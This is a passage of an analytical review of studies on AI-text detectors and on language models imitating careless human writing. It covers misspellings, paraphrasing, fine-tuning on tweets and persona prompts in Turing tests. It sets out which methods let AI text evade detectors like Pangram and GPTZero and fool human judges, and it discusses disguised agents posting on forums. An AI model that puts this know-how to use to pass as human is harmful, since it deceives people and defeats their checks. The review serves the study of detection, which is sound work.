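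Gemini also copied from the samples. Ameen and colleagues counted how many of each rewrite's five-word sequences came straight from the author's text. QuillBot's mean score was 15.2% for rewrites that had taken less than 5% of their sequences from the sample, and 1.5% for those that had taken more than 20%. It would be no surprise if a text containing stretches of human prose looked more human. Copying can't account for the whole effect, though, as even the rewrites with little of it scored far below the original answers. (The count would not pick up close paraphrases.)

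The scores varied greatly with the author. For ten authors, including the essayist Jia Tolentino, the novelist Haruki Murakami and the columnist George Monbiot, every rewrite scored 0%. For six others, including the physicist Brian Greene, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the journalist Fareed Zakaria, the mean score stayed above 50%. Ameen and colleagues noticed that the authors whose imitations stayed detectable mostly explain ideas, science or policy, while personal or conversational prose was more common among those whose imitations escaped detection. They suggest that QuillBot may treat measured explanation as AI-like no matter who wrote it, but they did not check this by scoring the authors' own writing.

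Copying could also explain the pattern. For eight of the ten authors whose rewrites all scored 0%, the median rewrite took at least 12% of its five-word sequences from the sample, compared with 1% or less for the six who stayed detectable. Gemini may have produced more human-looking text for the personal writers partly because it copied more of their sentences. Neither explanation fits Monbiot well. He mostly writes argumentative columns on politics and the environment, and the median rewrite in his style copied nothing, yet all 19 scored 0%.

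Epoch found the opposite pattern by genre. Its detectors missed few imitations of fiction and, apart from Originality.ai, few imitations of blogs. Scientific writing, the most expository of the three genres, went undetected most often. Differences between the two studies may explain this. They used different detectors, and Greene's explanations of physics for general readers are very different from research papers. Epoch's models also wrote new pieces, whereas Gemini rewrote existing answers. But the idea that personal prose evades detection more easily is based on one detector and a sample full of copied phrases, and the evidence for Pangram and GPTZero is against it.

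### Imitating a particular person

A text can evade a detector without sounding much like the author it is supposed to imitate. Forensic linguists, who compare texts to establish who wrote them, can measure that resemblance. Gupta and Ishihara (2026) used one of their methods in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* to test six models that were current in January 2026. The models imitated 100 Amazon reviewers, who were ordinary people rather than professional writers.

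Each model read three reviews by one person and wrote a new review of a different kind of product. A neural network trained to recognise authors then converted each review into a point, with texts by the same person tending to lie close together. Gupta and Ishihara used pairs of real reviews to find the distance that best separated pairs by the same author from pairs by different authors. An imitation counted as successful if it fell within that distance of the person's real reviews.

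Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5% of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5%. DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT-5.2 never succeeded. On average, two real reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. GPT-5.2's imitations were on average 0.45 from their targets, so a real review by a different customer would typically have been closer.

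Gemini's lead came largely from copying, as in the QuillBot study. Gupta and Ishihara found 743 exact sentence matches between its imitations and the reviews it had read, and 690 when the instructions forbade copying. They found 58 matches when they compared the reviewers' own texts with one another. The test was also easier than imitating a typical customer, because Gupta and Ishihara had picked the 100 most consistent writers from a pool of 2,144, and most of the models did better the more consistent their target was.

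An agent on a forum rarely has to imitate a particular person, since nobody there knows how its invented character should write. The reviews are still informative because the models kept styles of their own while imitating someone else's. Gupta and Ishihara trained classifiers to sort the reviews by source. The classifiers correctly identified more than 95% of the human reviews and usually identified which model had written the others. Gemini's reviews were the most likely to pass for human. Gupta and Ishihara also cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, in which models imitated individuals better in news articles and emails than in forum posts and blogs. Informal writing may be harder to imitate, which would fit the contrast between science and blogs in Epoch's results and put agents that post on forums at a disadvantage.

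### Inserting misspellings

The imitation tests changed a model's style without setting out to add mistakes. For misspellings, the main evidence comes from a benchmark published in 2024. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, assembled more than six million texts by 11 models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The collection includes copies that the researchers altered in 11 ways, one of which was to insert common misspellings. They compared detectors at a false-positive rate of 5%:

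| Detector | AI texts caught, unaltered | AI texts caught, with misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | 85.0% | 78.6% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 78.0% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 69.5% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| GLTR | 62.6% | 59.8% |
| RoBERTa, trained on GPT-2 text | 56.7% | 39.5% |

Only the RoBERTa classifier, which was trained on the output of a 2019 model, lost much accuracy. GPTZero's starting accuracy was low because the benchmark includes base models, not because of spelling. GPTZero caught 99.4% of ChatGPT's texts and 95.6% of those by the tuned version of Mistral, a French open model, but only 28.9% of those by Mistral's base version. The gap in detection between base and tuned models was therefore already visible in 2024.

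Replacing words with synonyms reduced some detectors' accuracy far more than misspelling words did. When software swapped in synonyms for some of the words, the share of texts that Binoculars detected fell from 79.6% to 43.5%. Both changes make words less predictable, but the synonyms affected many more words. Dugan and colleagues chose to keep all their alterations inconspicuous, and they misspelled very few words.

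*Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) reports that, in a sample of texts from the RAID benchmark, the misspelling procedure had left 22% unchanged and the rest nearly identical to the originals. Shill and Nandi then ran nine freely available detectors on the sample at a false-positive rate of 1%. With misspellings, the share of AI texts each detector caught fell by 1 to 7 percentage points. Binoculars went from 74% to 72%, and Lastde, which had the largest loss, went from 41% to 34%.

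People misspell words too, so Shill and Nandi also tested human texts with the same kind of errors. When both the human and AI texts contained misspellings, every detector told them apart almost exactly as well as when neither did. Inserting misspellings therefore does little to hide AI writing on a forum where everyone makes mistakes.

Developers can also prepare for alterations they expect. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) describes a contest in which teams built detectors for RAID's altered texts. Once developers knew about the alterations, their trained classifiers detected many kinds of altered text well. Paraphrasing and synonyms were among the alterations that remained difficult, and the organisers did not mention misspellings as a problem.

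No published study seems to have tested misspellings on the 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero or Originality.ai. RAID tested the 2024 versions of GPTZero and Originality.ai but not Pangram, and Shill and Nandi tested no commercial products. The older results suggest that adding a few errors to finished AI prose would have little effect on detection. They don't cover text with an error in every line, or text that a model writes carelessly from the start, with shorter sentences, looser structure, less information and worse spelling.

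### Rewriting AI text to look more human

*Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, March 2026) comes closer to testing deliberately bad writing. A small language model rewrote 200 AI answers from each of two collections in two stages. The light stage made the wording more informal and varied the sentences. The heavy stage reworked the result to remove more signs of AI, add conversational imperfections and allow minor grammatical errors. Five open classifiers, all trained to recognise ChatGPT's answers, scored every version.

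In nine of ten comparisons, the classifiers separated lightly rewritten answers from human ones better than they had separated the originals. Baidya and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model added patterns of its own to those already in the text. In their figures, a classifier called DistilBERT caught 99.5% of the original answers in one collection but 89.5% after light rewriting, which contradicts their statement that light rewriting never reduced detectability.

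Heavy rewriting helped the texts escape detection, but four of the classifiers still caught between 85% and 92% of them, and DistilBERT caught about two-thirds. These rates overstate how well the classifiers work, because some also gave high scores to a large share of the human answers. The experiment can't show how much the imperfections and bad grammar contributed, since the heavy stage also removed lists and formal transitions and was applied to texts that had already been rewritten once. Baidya and colleagues used a model far smaller than those behind today's agents, and a stronger one might have made more convincing mistakes.

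Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on AI text that a commercial tool had rewritten to look human. Across their combinations of genre and model, Pangram missed between 0% and 5% of the rewritten passages, Originality.ai between 2% and 21%, and GPTZero between 26% and 77%. GPTZero's developers had not yet trained it on such text.

The sample texts that Jabarian and Imas print suggest that the tool made the writing worse. One rewritten news story includes sentences that make no sense, and the tool added a recommendation from a "Council of Mayo Clinic" to a short text on respectful language. These changes did little to mislead Pangram, so worse writing doesn't automatically look human to a classifier. But other rewriting software built to evade detection has gotten past some detectors, according to studies that Shill and Nandi cite.

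Agents often post only a sentence or two, and some detectors do worse on short texts. When Shill and Nandi cut texts to 50 words, the share that Fast-DetectGPT caught fell from 72% to 32%. RADAR seemed to improve, but only because it now flagged 61% of the human texts as well. The commercial classifiers did better in Jabarian and Imas's test of passages under 50 words. Depending on the genre and model, Pangram missed 0% to 7% of the AI passages and GPTZero missed 0% to 20%, excluding news, for which there were only a handful of passages. Short length therefore hampers Pangram less than the results for scoring methods suggest. But those passages were in the models' ordinary style, and Epoch's imitations were about 500 words long, so neither study shows how well Pangram would detect a short comment that imitates a person.

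## How well models reproduce careless or unskilled writing

A model that writes worse on purpose may still not write like a careless or unskilled person. Weak writers differ from good ones in vocabulary, sentence structure, spelling and content all at once. Researchers who need simulated pupils, customers or social media users for their experiments have measured how closely models match real ones, mostly for purposes other than evading detectors.

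### The number and the pattern of errors

A model can make as many errors per hundred words as a person and still not reproduce the pattern of a person's errors. The pattern consists of the kinds of errors, the words they affect and how they fit with the rest of the text.

Typing slips depend partly on the keyboard. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) lists four types: hitting the wrong key, typically a neighbouring one; hitting an extra key; omitting a letter; and swapping two letters, often because the hands are out of sync. Someone in a hurry might therefore type "the" as "teh" or "tge", but hardly ever as "tpe".

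*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) reports that the most frequent errors made by people learning English include misspellings and wrong or missing articles, prepositions and verb forms, and that errors typically affect 10 to 20% of the words in collections of learners' writing. An agent posing as a native speaker can believably type "teh" now and then, but not if it also leaves out every second "the", even if its total number of errors is low.

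Producing a single convincing error seems to be easier for models than combining errors in the right proportions and fitting them to the sentences around them. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025), a model imitating a Polish beginner who spells English by ear wrote "lajn" for "line", as a Polish speaker might well do.

### School essays written to a target score

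*SWIM* (Do, Kontak and Sachan, 2026) tested whether models can write like school students of a given ability. It used a public collection of nearly 13,000 essays by students in grades 7 to 10, which human raters had scored for overall quality and for several traits, such as content, organisation and conventions (spelling, grammar, capitals and punctuation). A model received the essay task and a set of target scores, and had to write an essay that deserved them. A separate model, trained on the real essays, then scored the result.

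Do and colleagues measured the match between target and score with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² O(i, j) / Σ (i − j)² E(i, j)

Here O(i, j) is the number of essays with target i that received score j, and E(i, j) is the number expected if targets and scores were paired at random. Because the formula squares the difference between target and score, a three-point miss counts nine times as much as a one-point miss. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

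Suppose a model writes four essays with target scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and they score 2, 2, 3 and 3. The squared differences between targets and scores add up to 2. Pairing the targets and scores at random would give 6 on average, so kappa is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. If all four essays scored 3 regardless of target, both sums would be 6 and kappa would be 0.

| Model | Average agreement over all traits | Agreement on conventions |
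|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 0.51 to 0.58 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 0.19 to 0.42 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on essays | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on essays, then on scores | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on essays, then on scores | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The ranges for the prompted models cover different ways of describing the target, with and without five real essays as examples. Examples helped both Claude and GPT-5.4, but conventions remained their weakest trait throughout. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, largely ignored the targets when prompted. Without examples, its essays had a median length of 304 words, compared with 167 for the students' essays, and a quarter of Qwen's essays got the highest possible score.

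Training on real essays and their scores made the small models far better at writing essays that match a target score. In a further round of training, each model wrote several essays for each target, and the training favoured those that scored closest to it. Both small models then did better on average than either large one, although Claude still did better on the longest task, a personal story with only 723 student essays to train on.

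Do and colleagues conclude that prompting controls the content of a simulated student's writing but not its form. With one set of instructions, Claude's agreement averaged 0.70 on the traits they class as content and 0.46 on those they class as form. Some of this gap may come from the tasks, because the raters scored most of the content traits only on essays about a set text, and the form traits only on arguments and stories. The scoring model doesn't explain the low figures for conventions, since on real essays it agreed with human raters almost as well on conventions (0.69) as on all traits together (0.71).

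### Too many mistakes or too few

Agreement on scores doesn't show whether an essay contains the kinds of mistakes students make, so Do and colleagues counted errors with an automatic grammar checker. They checked the essays whose overall target scores were in the bottom third of the range, 247 from each source. Claude wrote its essays for this comparison without seeing any examples.

| | Real students | Claude, prompted | Trained on essays | Trained on essays, then on scores |
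|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical errors per 100 words | 1.04 | 1.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Spelling errors per 100 words | 4.22 | 6.31 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Capitalisation errors per 100 words | 0.65 | 12.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Clauses per sentence | 3.15 | 1.52 | 3.51 | 3.45 |

Claude made grammatical errors at close to the students' rate, but it misspelled 50% more words than they did. It also made a capitalisation error about every eight words, compared with about every 150 words for the students, and its sentences were much too simple.

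In an invented example, a model imitating a weak essay might write "computers r good. u can lern stuff. i like them alot." A real student is more likely to write something like "Computers are good because you can talk to your friends and if you need help with homework you just look it up and then your done." The student's sentence has only one misspelling, but it strings clauses together, as weak writers often do. They may also run two sentences together by leaving out a full stop.

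The trained models, by contrast, wrote sentences with roughly the right number of clauses but made far too few mistakes, especially when imitating weak students. After training on essays alone, the model's rate of grammatical errors was 84% below the students' at low targets and 5% below at high targets.

Do and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning is responsible, because it rewards fluent, correct prose. The way models choose words may also contribute. A student who can't spell "definitely" might write "definately", "definatly" or "defiantly". Even if an error is likely, each of these may be less probable than the correct spelling, so a model that favours the most probable word will usually spell it correctly. Do and colleagues did not test this.

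The further training on scores removed the remaining grammatical errors, yet it improved agreement on every trait, including conventions. An essay can apparently get the intended low score without the errors a weak writer would make. In one example from the paper, with a target of 1 out of 4, the model wrote two short, correctly spelled sentences that said almost nothing about the text, and the scoring model gave them a 1. No human readers judged whether a student could have written such essays.

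*Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026) describes models trained to write English learners' essays with the errors marked. Their mix of error types was fairly close to that of real learners, but the essays generally contained fewer errors than learners make, especially at lower proficiency levels. Claude, by contrast, made the right number of grammatical errors but in the wrong kind of sentence.

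### Replies in the manner of social media users

Online agents are more likely to write comments than school essays. For *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies to real messages on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Each reply was meant to sound like a particular user or, on Bluesky, a group of similar users. They then trained a classifier to tell human replies from AI ones, using equal numbers of each so that guessing would be right half the time.

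When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. The replies became harder to recognise when the models also saw examples of the user's writing and relevant earlier posts. Pagan and colleagues then had each model write 20 versions of every reply and kept the one that a second classifier rated most human. Even then, the first classifier was right about 70 to 80% of the time.

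Emotion remained one of the clearest differences between the models' replies and people's. Before the improvements, measured toxicity (abusive or hostile language) was among the most useful cues for telling them apart, for nearly every model on all three platforms. The replies also differed in how often they used words for positive emotion, affection and optimism. The improvements removed many differences in subject and formatting, such as the number of hashtags, but toxicity became relatively more important on X and Reddit, and average word length became the strongest cue on all three platforms.

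Base models were generally harder to recognise than instruction-tuned ones, which is also true for commercial detectors. This suggests that a tuned model's reply in a political argument may still stand out despite its misspellings, because it is too good-tempered.

Pagan and colleagues also report a trade-off between seeming human and keeping the meaning. They compared each AI reply with the user's real reply on a scale of similarity in meaning, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the closest match. As the AI replies became harder to recognise as AI, the median similarity fell from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, from 0.18 to 0.16 on X and from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit. Choosing the version closest in meaning to the user's reply raised the similarity well above these figures, but did not reliably make the replies seem more human.

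The trade-off between seeming human and matching the meaning of a person's real reply is weaker than it sounds. The version that seemed most human was also the closest in meaning in about 5 to 10% of cases, and chance would give 5%. If the two goals conflicted, that overlap should be below 5%. A model also scores lower on meaning when it fails to guess what one person happened to say. Another person replying to the same message might differ just as much, but Pagan and colleagues did not measure that. An operator who wants an agent to make a particular point doesn't need it to match anyone's real reply.

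Eight of the nine models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). The ninth, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, did no better than the smaller version. This is a single comparison between base models from 2024, so it is weak evidence about the much stronger models that today's agents use.

### Models trained on people's posts

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained four instruction-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on up to 2,000 real tweets about various subjects. The models then wrote tweets that took a given position on one of 11 controversial topics, such as Brexit or abortion. The researchers compared these with 11,000 human tweets on the same topics from before March 2022.

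GPTZero correctly classified 94.5% of a balanced set of human tweets and tweets from GPT-4o without the extra training. When the tweets came from the trained model, GPTZero's accuracy fell to 49.4%, no better than guessing, and three other ready-made detectors did about as badly. Human readers were right only 54% of the time.

The training changed the length and emoji use of GPT-4o's tweets as well as their spelling. GPT-4o misspelled words about half as often as people before training and slightly more often than people afterwards. Dawkins and colleagues rated each difference between human and AI tweets on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the two overlap completely. Misspellings scored −0.05 before training, so they did little to distinguish AI tweets from human ones even then. Length scored 0.60 and emojis 0.92 before training, and both scored below 0.1 afterwards.

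Before training, the Llama models used more internet slang than people did. Llama-3-8B also favored different terms, relying heavily on "ppl" and "omg", while people preferred "lol" and "u". Training reduced these differences. It also restored swearing to about the human rate, although OpenAI's content filter had screened the tweets used to train GPT-4o.

### Reconciling the results

The two studies' results agree more closely than their conclusions suggest. Dawkins and colleagues also trained a classifier on tweets from the model it had to recognise, much as Pagan and colleagues did. It classified 99.9% of tweets correctly before GPT-4o's extra training and 71.6% afterwards, which is within Pagan and colleagues' range of 70 to 80%. Ready-made detectors did far worse because they had not been trained on this model's writing.

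The classifier needed quite specific training examples. Its accuracy on the retrained model's tweets was about 50% when it was trained on the original GPT-4o's tweets, and between 60 and 69% when it was trained on tweets from other models that had learned from the same human tweets. Someone who keeps a retrained model private therefore has a considerable advantage in avoiding detection. Even the best classifier caught only 13% of the model's tweets when set to mislabel 1% of human ones, so an accuracy of 72% is little use for accusing anyone based on a single post.

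*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) found a similar dependence on training data with scientific abstracts. Pangram caught 96% of ordinary AI text but only 27% of text that a model had rewritten to evade it. Yet classifiers trained on matching examples could tell human and AI text apart almost perfectly, sometimes from a single sentence. The AI texts came from prompted models, and prompting seems to help text evade an existing detector but not a new one trained on similar text. Training a model on human posts seems to make its writing more like people's, so that even a new classifier makes many mistakes. Subject matter could also explain part of the difference, since abstracts and tweets have little in common.

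Pagan and colleagues found that such training had mixed effects and made some base models easier to recognise. But they added it after giving the models examples and earlier posts, which left less to gain. It helped their instruction-tuned models more, the only kind Dawkins and colleagues tested. Dawkins and colleagues also removed links and mentions of other users, which the retrained models handled badly, and this made the models' tweets harder to recognise. The remaining disagreement would be easier to settle if someone ran the same retrained models, small and large, on both tasks and tested the results with a matched classifier and current commercial detectors.

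### Prompting a chatbot to act like its users

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) compared prompting and training as ways to make models imitate another kind of careless writing, the messages people send to chatbots. They prompted GPT-4o and three other instruction-tuned models to write like real users, with short messages and occasional typing errors. Pangram gave these messages an average human score of 0 to 3%, compared with 90% for real users' messages. Models trained on real users' messages scored 77 to 81%.

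Those trained models started as base models, which commercial detectors rarely flag, so training may explain only part of their success. The tweets are better evidence for the effect of training, because Dawkins and colleagues started with tuned models. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) adds evidence that prompting does little. Wang, Tripto and colleagues gave models five writing samples from each of 400 ordinary people, and GPTZero still readily recognised the imitations. More samples barely improved the style.

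Most operators prompt a ready-made model rather than training one, so their agents probably write more like the prompted models in these studies. Training can make a model much more convincing. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to play customers in service chats, and human judges identified its conversations at close to chance.

Naous and colleagues also tested something close to feigned ignorance. A simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer, which someone who really needed to know couldn't give. GPT-4o, which had instructions to act as the person asking, stayed in its role only 39% of the time and otherwise named one or two of the options. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and less capable model, stayed in its role 80% of the time, and the models trained on users' messages did so between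 91 and 98% of the time. Guesses counted as failures, although a real person might guess too, and there is no human figure for comparison.

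## Turing tests in live chat

Unlike a tweet or product review, which is finished before anyone judges it, a live chat requires a model to keep seeming human as it answers unexpected questions. Turing thought deliberate mistakes would help a machine do this. Since 2023, researchers have run enough chats between people and language models to show how often the models pass, but the results don't always explain why.

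### Tests with one partner

The largest test was a game called "Human or Not?", which Jannai and colleagues ran in 2023. Players chatted for two minutes with an anonymous partner, then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. More than 1.5 million people played in the first month. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that they guessed correctly in 68% of chats overall but in only 60% of those with a bot. The bots had personas with life stories, slang and intentional imperfections, and might leave in the middle of a game. Because the bots combined these features, the 60% figure can't show how much the imperfections helped. Players also had little evidence to judge by, since messages were short and each side had to wait its turn.

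Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then both at the University of California San Diego, began with the same one-partner format. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they tried OpenAI's GPT-4 with eight prompts, and the prompt mattered at least as much as the model. With the best prompt, judges took GPT-4 for a person in half of its 855 games. With the worst, they did so in 6%, though that prompt had only 18 games. Jones and Bergen also entered ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that slots keywords from the user's messages into stock replies. It passed in 22% of its games, a higher rate than GPT-4 achieved with three of the eight prompts.

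In two studies of live-chat Turing tests, judges accepted real people as human only about two-thirds of the time. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports a pass rate of 66% for humans and 49.7% for GPT-4 with its best prompt. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), judges accepted real people as human in 67% of five-minute chats, GPT-4 in 54% and ELIZA in 22%.

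When a judge chats with only one partner, a score of 50% is hard to interpret, because the judge must compare that partner with an imagined person. A judge who suspects everyone will also reject people along with machines. GPT-4 scored 54%, still some way behind the humans.

### Two conversations at once

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, therefore went back to Turing's own format, with both a person and a machine in every game. They posted a first version in March 2025 and published the final one in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in May 2026. In this format, the judge can compare the two directly and knows that exactly one is human, so a machine indistinguishable from a person should win half its games. In earlier three-party tests with older language models, judges identified the machine more than 90% of the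 time.

The participants were 126 psychology students at UC San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Each played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human "witness", who tried to convince the judge that they were human. The judge chatted with a human and a machine side by side in an interface that resembled an ordinary messaging app. Messages could be up to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that speed wouldn't give it away. After five minutes, or sooner if they had decided, judges picked the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason.

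Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games. The typical conversation had eight messages, so a judge usually decided after about four from each witness. The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human:

| Machine | Students | Online participants | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
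| Llama-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA served as a check on whether the judges were paying attention. If they had chosen at random, every machine would have won about half its games and seemed able to pass as human. ELIZA won far fewer than half in both groups, so the judges could tell people from at least one machine.

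The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona doesn't need that check, because random clicking can't produce its 73%. Judges in both groups, students and online participants, picked it over the real person significantly more often than chance. Online participants also picked Llama with the persona more often than chance, while students picked it about as often as they picked the real person.

Some judges who judged ELIZA to be human explained that it was sarcastic, or too rude to be an AI. They were picturing a modern chatbot, and ELIZA, a crude program from the 1960s, didn't resemble one. As in the early Loebner contests, the verdicts depended on what judges expected of a machine.

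### Models that knew the goal but not the method

The prompt without the persona also told the models to seem human and gave them the rules of the game, recent news and other background that the human participants would know. The persona prompt added a character, a young and rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Adding this character raised the rate at which GPT-4.5 was judged human by 37 percentage points, and Llama's rate by 18.

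Without it, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Among the online participants, neither GPT-4.5 nor Llama fell significantly below chance, but the students correctly identified each as the AI nearly three times in four. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but have "maybe not as much the ability to figure out what it would take".

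Jones and Bergen argue that a model that needs a persona to pass has still passed, because every program needs some kind of instruction and developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. This is a fair argument about whether a machine can pass. The need for a persona matters more when estimating how many disguised agents there are, because in 2025 an operator who simply told a model to seem human would have got a much weaker disguise than one who knew what to ask for.

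A later experiment suggests that operators may no longer need to know that writing worse helps a model pass as human. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They described the experiment to the model, asked it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator, and used what it wrote. The model's persona was an ordinary young Finnish adult who chats casually, forgets things and doesn't write too well.

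Judges put written questions to a person and to GPT-5.2 and saw both answers at once. After at least three questions, each of the 36 judges gave a final verdict. Segersven and Henttonen counted the judges who were merely guessing as undecided and calculated an identification ratio:

IR = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A ratio of 1 means every judge was right, and 0 means as many judges were right as wrong. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided, so the ratio was 1/36, or 0.03. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the judges would succeed, partly because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and partly because spoken Finnish differs so much from written Finnish.

 

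The Finnish result is weaker evidence than the American one. With so few games, judges who could really spot the machine 60% of the time might easily have produced the same score, and the study didn't include ELIZA as a check on the judges. The researchers also told GPT-5.2 how long the human's answer was so that it could match the length, which an agent online wouldn't know. The comparison does show that a person no longer has to invent a character for the model to play, but it can't show that newer models are better at working out how to pass, because the model, the language and the format all differ from the earlier study.

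### Whether the errors deserve the credit

Neither study tested errors separately from the rest of the persona. The American persona changed the model's age, temperament, interests and vocabulary all at once, and Jones and Bergen compared it only with no persona, so the 37-point difference reflects the persona as a whole. GPT-4.5 may have won because it made mistakes, wrote short, offhand replies, stopped being helpful, or had an excuse for saying little as a shy young person.

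UC San Diego's account of the study reports Bergen's explanation that the models were winning because they made mistakes like a human would. That may be true, but the experiment didn't test it. Testing it would require trying the same character with and without mistakes, and the mistakes without the character.

Jones and Bergen are more cautious in the paper. They accept that simple tricks of grammar and vocabulary partly explain why the models passed. But they argue that although a machine might fail for superficial reasons, it couldn't pass on tricks alone, because in a three-party game it has to seem more human than a real person.

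A judge who believes that machines always punctuate correctly will take whichever witness drops an apostrophe to be the human. If the machine drops one and the real person types carefully, the machine wins. Jones and Bergen come close to conceding that typing style can decide the result when they suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they, too, had played an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang.

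The Finnish judges behaved much as this objection predicts. They gave a reason after every answer, and in 23 cases they cited colloquial language in one of the answers, which they always took as a sign of a person. Of those 23 judgements, only two were correct, while fifteen were wrong and six undecided. In one example from Segersven and Henttonen, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One wrote informally about not worrying what others think. The other recommended taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge chose the first as human, citing a missing comma and a spoken form much like "gonna".

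This is the best evidence from live tests that careless writing itself sways judges, but it comes from only 16 people, and only from the cases where they mentioned the cue. It also doesn't show that GPT-5.2 would have failed in standard Finnish, since judges might then have relied on other cues.

### What judges asked and what they noticed

Most of the American judges made small talk. They asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Only 12% of games included the kind of knowledge or reasoning question that Turing imagined. In 19%, the judge asked whether the witness was human.

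The most accurate judges were those who typed something strange, such as random keys or nonsense words, or who tried a standard trick for overriding a model's instructions. (Joseph Weintraub had recommended gibberish against his own program in 1991.) Few judges tried either approach. Jones and Bergen point out that those who did may have been better at the game anyway, so the tactics may not explain their accuracy. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, perhaps because models' training data contains so much about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

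Judges most often cited the witness's linguistic style, including typing errors, as the reason for their verdict (27% of reasons). Another 23% of reasons concerned the flow of the conversation, such as a witness who kept dodging questions. Many judges reported only a gut feeling.

Judges tended to be right when they chose a witness as human for not knowing something, which made ignorance a much better guide than most of these. One judge wrote, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." If the models had often feigned ignorance convincingly, this cue would have misled people, as colloquial language did in Finland. The models seem to have either rarely feigned ignorance or done it unconvincingly. Slang was apparently easier for them, though Jones and Bergen didn't count how often the models tried each.

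In the Finnish test, too, judges did worst when they relied on language. Their identification ratio was −0.35 for judgements based on linguistic cues, 0.14 for those based on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, and 0.29 for those based on what language models can and can't do. The last figure comes from 24 judgements and narrowly missed statistical significance. Segersven and Henttonen also cite a Turing test among rock climbers in which the model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Questions about experience may work better when fewer people have written about that experience.

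### Software reading the same chats

A persona that misled people did little to fool a detector. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), including Jones, tested whether software could pick out the conversation with the human witness in each of 557 pairs from the American test. They left out the shortest conversations. GPTZero chose correctly in 89% of pairs when it saw only the witnesses' messages, while the original judges had been right in 55% of the same games.

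The effect of the persona differed sharply:

| Judge | Accuracy, no persona | Accuracy, with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 69% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |

GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same with and without the persona. Claude and GPT-5.5, which read the chats much as a person would, were nearly perfect at detecting the plain models but not much better than guessing when the models used the persona. GPTZero had difficulty only with ELIZA, which it identified 59% of the time, while Claude and GPT-5.5 identified it every time. GPTZero was trained on the output of language models, and ELIZA isn't one, so there is no particular reason to expect GPTZero to recognise it.

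Hager and colleagues explain the difference by saying that GPTZero measures word probabilities. GPTZero is now a trained classifier, but the general point still holds that the persona changed the cues people look for but not the patterns the software uses. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with short written answers. Typing errors still helped to distinguish people from GPT-5, but human judges made only modest use of them.

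A website could not expect 89% accuracy from GPTZero, which in this test was given a human conversation alongside each machine one and only had to pick the more human of the two. When it had to label conversations one at a time, it was right 77% of the time. GPTZero was also newer than the models it was tested on and may have been trained on their output.

### Longer games, better judges and higher stakes

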